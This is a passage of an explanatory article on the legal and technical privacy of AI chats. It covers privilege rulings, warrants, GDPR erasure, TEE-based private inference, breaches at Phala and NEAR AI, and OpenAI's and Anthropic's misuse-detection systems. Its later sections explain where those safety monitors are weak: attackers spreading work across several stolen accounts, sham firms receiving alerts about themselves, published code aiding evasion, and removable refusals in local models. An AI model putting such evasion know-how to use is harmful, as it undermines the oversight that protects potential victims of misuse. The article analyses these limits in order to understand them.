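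A service that could not read or share Heppner's prompts would have weakened the argument that they were not confidential, but his privilege claim would still have failed because Claude is not a lawyer.

On June 3, 2026, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court reached the opposite result in a commercial dispute, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. After privately reading the disputed ChatGPT conversations, he ruled that a non-lawyer's chats can be work product if that person prepared them in anticipation of litigation. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), he agreed with two federal rulings that people don't lose this protection by sharing such material with an AI tool. They lose it only if they disclose the material to an opponent or make it much likelier that an opponent will get it. The company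 still had to hand over some pages that did not qualify, along with any discovery material it had given ChatGPT.

The judges differ mainly over whose preparation work-product protection covers. The Texas rules expressly cover material that a party prepares for itself, as does the federal rule for civil cases. Heppner's was a criminal case, and Rakoff relied on earlier decisions that tie the doctrine to lawyers' thinking. He held that the documents had never been protected as work product because no lawyer had asked for them. Foley & Lardner describe the split as a disagreement over whether using AI waives work-product protection, but Rakoff's holding that sharing information with Claude caused a waiver concerned attorney–client privilege.

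One of the two federal rulings, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, protected the chats of a woman who was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer. It came out on February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court. In June a New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, also blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). All these decisions come from trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree. They also protect only people who are preparing for litigation. The nurse might qualify if she was already expecting a lawsuit when she typed her question, but probably not if she was just frightened for the patient.

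### Should the law create one?

Federal courts can recognize new privileges without Congress, and the Supreme Court did so for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). It reasoned that patients would hold back if courts could hear what they said, so without the privilege, much of the evidence it keeps out of court would never have existed. On that reasoning, courts lose little evidence to the privilege, and it helps patients a lot.

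The argument is weaker than it looks for chatbots, because people already tell ChatGPT extraordinary things without any privilege. The evidence therefore exists, and a privilege would hide it. Supporters can answer that many users wrongly assume their chats are private, and will stop confiding as cases like Schaefer's become known. That may happen, but the evidence for it so far is mostly anecdotal, such as the few alarmed Reddit users Quartz quotes from the time of the preservation order.

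Ira Robbins, a law professor whose essay *Against an AI Privilege* Rakoff cites, argues that recognized privileges need "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. This explains well why no existing privilege covers Claude, but it is a weaker reason never to create one. Spouses have a privilege without owing each other professional duties, and privileges usually exist to let people seek help candidly, which someone can do with a machine. Still, Robbins identifies what the public would lose under an AI privilege. A licensing board can intervene when a therapist gives terrible advice in secret, but nobody has that power over a chatbot, and the logs may be the only record of what it told a suicidal teenager.

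Peter Swire, who teaches privacy law at Georgia Tech, told Quartz that he could imagine a privilege in limited circumstances, where the service clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer. He considers treating every chat like a psychiatric session a very different proposal. He also said that companies always prefer rules that shield them from liability. That applies to Altman, because OpenAI is a defendant in many lawsuits in which chats are evidence. Swire's version is more workable, but it would cover the nurse only if she chose such a service before she asked.

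Laura Abelson, an evidence law expert at Southern Methodist University, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to find such chats privileged unless legislators act.

### Warrants and the third-party doctrine

Privilege limits what anyone can use in court, while the Fourth Amendment limits only the government. The government generally needs a warrant based on probable cause to search a person's papers or phone. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they hand to a company. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, reasoning that customers accept the risk that a company will pass this information on.

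In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to a robbery suspect's phone location records. Police had obtained 127 days of records from his phone companies without a warrant, and the Court held 5–4 that they needed one. The majority reasoned that the records gave a detailed picture of his life and that he had not really shared them, because phones produce them automatically and people can hardly live without a phone. It called its decision narrow and did not overturn the older cases.

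Chats easily meet the first half of this test. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that they leave "no guessing at what your thought process is". The second half is harder to meet because users choose what to type, so the disclosure isn't automatic. Stein's phrase about chats that users "voluntarily disclosed" came from a civil case, but it closely resembles the third-party doctrine, and Rakoff quoted it against a criminal defendant within six weeks.

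Email is a better comparison for users. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that police need a warrant to read messages stored by an email provider, which it compared to a post office or telephone company. The same reasoning seems to apply to chatbots, because a person drafting a private letter in one is using a tool, much like an online word processor, and expects no human at the company to take an interest. A prosecutor could reply that a post office carries letters to somebody else, whereas the AI company's software reads the prompt and answers it, but that difference seems too small to matter much. Courts have not settled the question. OpenAI currently asks US police for a warrant before disclosing the content of chats, but it could change that policy.

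The main digital rights groups want stricter rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says police need a warrant to obtain chats, and urges AI companies to fight bulk demands, warn affected users and publish how many requests they get. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) has urged Congress since 2010 to require a warrant for all stored private content, and favours legal limits on what companies collect and keep. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) emphasises such limits even more, and wants companies to hold only the data they need to provide a service.

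EPIC's Mayu Tobin-Miyaji is doubtful about Altman's remedy. She told Quartz that confidentiality would not solve the safety problems, though she could see a case for protecting chats with vetted models that licensed professionals supervise. Limits on retention have a large advantage over a warrant rule because they also protect chats from hackers and newspapers. A warrant rule also doesn't help people who waive it, and Price said most people consent when police ask to look through their phones.

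### Deletion as a legal right in Europe

European users have stronger legal protection than American users. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires, and lets people demand its erasure. Britain has nearly the same law. A company can sometimes refuse erasure, for example if it needs the data for a legal claim, and it may monitor for abuse if it has a lawful basis and does no more than necessary. The GDPR therefore makes a company justify each thing it keeps, whereas an American company mostly has to honour its own privacy policy, but it does not give users a right to private inference.

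Italy's regulator has been the most active against chatbots. It blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and a way to object to training. The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company challenged in court, and blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. These actions mostly concerned training data, openness with users and the protection of children. They dealt much less with how long a company may keep an adult's chats for safety.

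The New York order of May 2025 conflicted with the right to erasure, and OpenAI could not fully satisfy both. A European could ask OpenAI to delete a chat, but Wang had told the company to keep it even if one of the "numerous privacy laws and regulations" that OpenAI had mentioned required deletion. She did not specify which laws. US courts have long held that foreign law does not remove their power to demand evidence from companies before them. Under the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose data is normally enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement.

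Maatman and colleagues report that the October agreement eased the conflict by excluding requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By then the order had applied for more than four months. OpenAI and the newspapers negotiated the exclusion, so European users have no assurance that the next American court will grant them a similar one.

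## Can a company detect misuse without being able to read chats?

A company can detect some misuse without reading chats. Software can scan them for signs of misuse where employees can't see them, and send out only a short warning. The company can run that software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or it can leave stored chats under the customer's control and let only software examine them. Either way, it loses the human reviewer who could read the conversation and judge whether, for example, a question about poison came from a frightened nurse or a poisoner.

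### From the nurse's phone to the TEE and back

When a protected machine starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one line of code. The machine also creates a public key and a matching private key. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the TEE, can unlock it. The processor puts the fingerprint and the public key into the attestation and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.

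The nurse's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published ones, and it should refuse to continue if either check fails. If both pass, the phone encrypts her question with the machine's public key and includes a key for encrypting the answer. The TEE decrypts the question, computes an answer and encrypts it with the phone's key. Well-designed software then erases the question and answer. The company's other servers carry only encrypted text.

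She relies on whoever has read the code, on the app, which could skip the check, and on the chip maker. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted signing secrets from such chips, and the owner of a data centre has the same access to every server in it.

AI companies have their own reason to want this technology, because the same hardware can stop data centre staff from copying a valuable model (Red Hat, *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, 2025).

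### Apple's five requirements

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, for requests too demanding for an iPhone's own chip, and set five requirements for it. The servers may use a person's data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards, even in error logs. The system must enforce this technically, without depending on outside components. Apple's engineers must have no special access to a running machine, even during an outage. An attacker must not be able to target one person without trying to compromise the whole system, so requests travel through another company's relay, which hides the sender's internet address from Apple. Lastly, outsiders must be able to verify all this, so Apple publishes the software it runs, and iPhones send data only to servers whose fingerprints appear in a public log.

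The relay and the log make targeted spying harder. Someone who had taken over one server could not steer the nurse's requests to it without knowing which requests were hers, and they could not tell. If a government ordered Apple to start copying prompts, Apple would have to publish the changed software before any iPhone would accept it.

These rules also prevent an abuse team from searching logs or reading conversations. Apple can add a filter to the published software, but it would check each request in isolation. These limits were probably easy to accept for a service that summarized emails and rewrote messages, because it is much less useful to an attacker than a model that can break into computers.

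Meta's Private Processing does for WhatsApp messages roughly what Apple's system does for iPhone requests, and Meta promises that not even its own staff can read them, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Google's version, Private AI Compute, runs on Google's own AI chips. Smaller providers combine Nvidia graphics processors that have a confidential mode with protected processors from Intel or AMD. Anthropic's white paper describes a research design that would confine readable prompts to a small protected program that loads and runs the model. The much larger software around that program would handle only encrypted text.

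### What Venice asks its users to trust

Venice offers several levels of privacy. In anonymous mode, Venice sends the prompt without the user's name to a company such as OpenAI, which can still read and log it. Private mode runs open-weight models on machines that are supposed to keep nothing, but the user has to trust Venice and the machines' operators on that. In TEE mode, the model runs in protected hardware, but the prompt passes through Venice's servers first, so Venice could still read it. End-to-end encryption is meant to prevent this by having the user's device encrypt the prompt for the TEE, so that Venice's servers only pass it along.

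Users of Venice's strongest mode still had to trust Venice. A researcher who goes by KTibow found that the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encrypted message, and that Venice's server rewrote it on every request. As Miller explains, a dishonest employee, or anyone who broke into Venice's servers, could have substituted another key and read the answers. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could also have made the model repeat the earlier conversation. KTibow did not show that anyone had done either. NEAR AI had designed the format, and Phala had kept it for older connections.

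Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without finding the flaw, and Miller did one of those reviews himself. He knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a component that NEAR AI and Phala share. He also knows of no provider whose bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws, covers that software. By contrast, Apple offered up to $1 million in 2024 for flaws in Private Cloud Compute. Anyone may check Venice's claims, but so far a few volunteers have done most of the checking.

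### Phala and NEAR AI in November 2026

Phala's *Private Inference* describes two encrypted connections, one from the customer to a gateway and one from the gateway to the machine running the model, each backed by a hardware certificate. HD Moore's fake secrets exposed a breach at Phala. The server involved was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the trusted execution environment (TEE) could not protect the prompts. The attacker also needed access to Phala's network and, according to Phala's incident report, got it through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open source developer, had previously reported similar bypass problems.

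Phala lost a lot of business because of the breach. Miller estimates that OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day. OpenRouter sent none after November 11.

At NEAR AI, the attacker got inside the TEE. The company serves models with SGLang, a free program whose administrative functions should require a password. NEAR AI had not set one and relied on its own proxy, a program that screens incoming requests, to keep outsiders away. The proxy also had a flaw, and between November 6 and 8 somebody got through and ran malicious code. NEAR AI's incident report attributes the attack to a vulnerability in SGLang, which is true but incomplete, because a password or a sound proxy would have blocked that route.

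Nobody broke the chips' protection in either case. It was off at Phala, and at NEAR AI it worked, but the program it protected had a vulnerability. Attestation let teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, review each version of the software. In August teemoon noted the missing password, but it missed the two flaws that turned this into a break-in. An ordinary provider's customers could not have reviewed the software at all, though such reviews help only if the company acts on the warnings.

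### Finding patterns in chats the company cannot open

A filter inside a TEE can stop a request that is dangerous by itself, but it cannot connect two innocent-looking requests made a week apart. Anthropic cited this problem when it began requiring retention in June 2026. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information over time. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept this, and their newer systems still store what people write, but the customer holds either the record or the key to it.

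OpenAI previewed its misuse detection system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. A business with zero data retention keeps its prompts and answers in storage that it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems scan it for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes an option, then in development, in which OpenAI stores the data but only the customer has the encryption keys. When the software detects possible misuse, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account.

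OpenAI could therefore cut off a security firm for "cyberattacks" without being able to see that the firm was testing a client's network. The firm can appeal, but it may have to show OpenAI the conversations to prove this, so customers the software flags may end up with less privacy than those it doesn't.

OpenAI makes exceptions to its promise that nobody there will look at customers' chats. Even under zero data retention (ZDR), it keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, for human review. In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. Under "Private Retention", it then keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. That legal exception suggests that someone other than the customer may be able to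 decrypt the logs. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read flagged content. Giving written notice is fair to honest customers, but it would also warn anyone misusing the model.

Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, gives the customer more control. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business can keep the records in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. Flags go straight to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Many regulated customers had asked for this because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents or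 drug-safety reports.

Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and for data that leaves their account. The fee for outgoing data suggests that chats are still sent to Anthropic's software for analysis. Storing the chats themselves therefore lets customers control who keeps them, but customers still need something like attestation if they want proof that nobody reads the chats in transit.

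Sending flags to the customer works well for stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to know, but a sham company planning an attack would receive the warning about itself. Anthropic limits the system to organizations it has approved, which should exclude most sham companies, and OpenAI's category signal gives it some chance of noticing them. Criminals who spread their work over several companies' stolen accounts are harder to detect, because the evidence is in separate stores under separate keys. Both companies say they want to detect coordination across accounts, but neither announcement explains how their software would compare the contents of two customers' stores.

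Someone also has to review the flagged requests, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now provide the staff to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's 5,000 employees each send 20 requests a day and the software wrongly flags one request in 10,000. The hospital gets ten false alarms a day. If one of them is the nurse's question about the wrong dose, the person who opens it works for her employer, and she might well have preferred that a stranger at Anthropic read it. These systems keep the hospital's secrets from the AI company but give employees no privacy from the hospital.

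Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the autumn of 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. Anthropic did not keep the records it had called essential in June for those customers, presumably because it would otherwise have lost their business.

### OpenAI's Private Inference test

On November 25, 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI was testing Private Inference, which uses TEEs and attestation, with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the product is in alpha and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. OpenAI sells it alongside Private Safety Processing, for which it has published a white paper.

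The two products could reinforce each other. Gogia thinks detection from limited signals is clearly feasible and the hard part is verifying it. If OpenAI ran its detection software inside an attested TEE and let outsiders inspect the code, customers could check that only a category and a severity left the TEE, instead of having to trust OpenAI about what its employees can see.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, similarly argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because OpenAI will want to change its detection software often as attackers adapt, and each change produces a new fingerprint that somebody has to inspect. Publishing the code would help customers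 trust it but would also help attackers learn how to avoid detection.

### Consumer accounts

If the nurse uses her own ChatGPT account, she gets none of these protections. Private Safety Processing excludes the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which never had zero data retention either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI is testing Private Inference only with businesses, and Anthropic's safeguards are for approved organizations.

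In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's Sam Altman (2025) called it extremely important to protect "the right to privacy in the use of AI". That November, during its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI said its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device (client-side encryption) so that even OpenAI could not read them. It also planned automated safety checks that would pass only serious cases to a small team of human reviewers.

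Client-side encryption alone can protect a saved history, but OpenAI would also need TEEs to protect chats while ChatGPT is replying. It is now testing TEEs with businesses. The OpenAI employee in charge, whom Faisal identifies as Shekar, called the test a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone". OpenAI says it is adding the protected computing capacity that a wider release would need, but the consumer version is still only planned.

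Businesses are easier to start with, because they pay more and have security staff who can receive alerts. On a consumer account, the only person to alert is the user, who may be the one planning the crime. OpenAI would have to decide whether its software could ever pass a private conversation to a human and, if so, tell users exactly when.

### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who can read the chat | What remains stored | What a court could obtain | What misuse detection remains |
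|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted chat | The user, the company's software and its authorized staff | The chat, until the user deletes it and often for some time after | The stored chats and account details; it can also order the company to stop deleting | Filters, searches across chats, human review |
| ZDR | The customer, and the company's software during processing | No lasting chat log at the company, apart from flagged images; the customer may keep its own | Account and billing records from the company; any chats the customer kept | Filters on each request |
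| Customer-held logs | The customer's authorized staff and the AI company's software | Chats in the customer's storage, or locked with the customer's keys | Chats from the customer; alerts or account records from the AI company | Automated searches across requests; review by the customer |
| TEE inference | The user and the code inside the TEE, if the protection works | Nothing on the server, if the code erases it; perhaps a history on the user's device | Account records from the company; any history from the device | Filters inside the TEE; no human review unless the code allows it |
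| Local open-weight model | The user and anyone with access to the device | Whatever the user's software saves | Whatever is on the device | The model's own refusals, which the user can remove |
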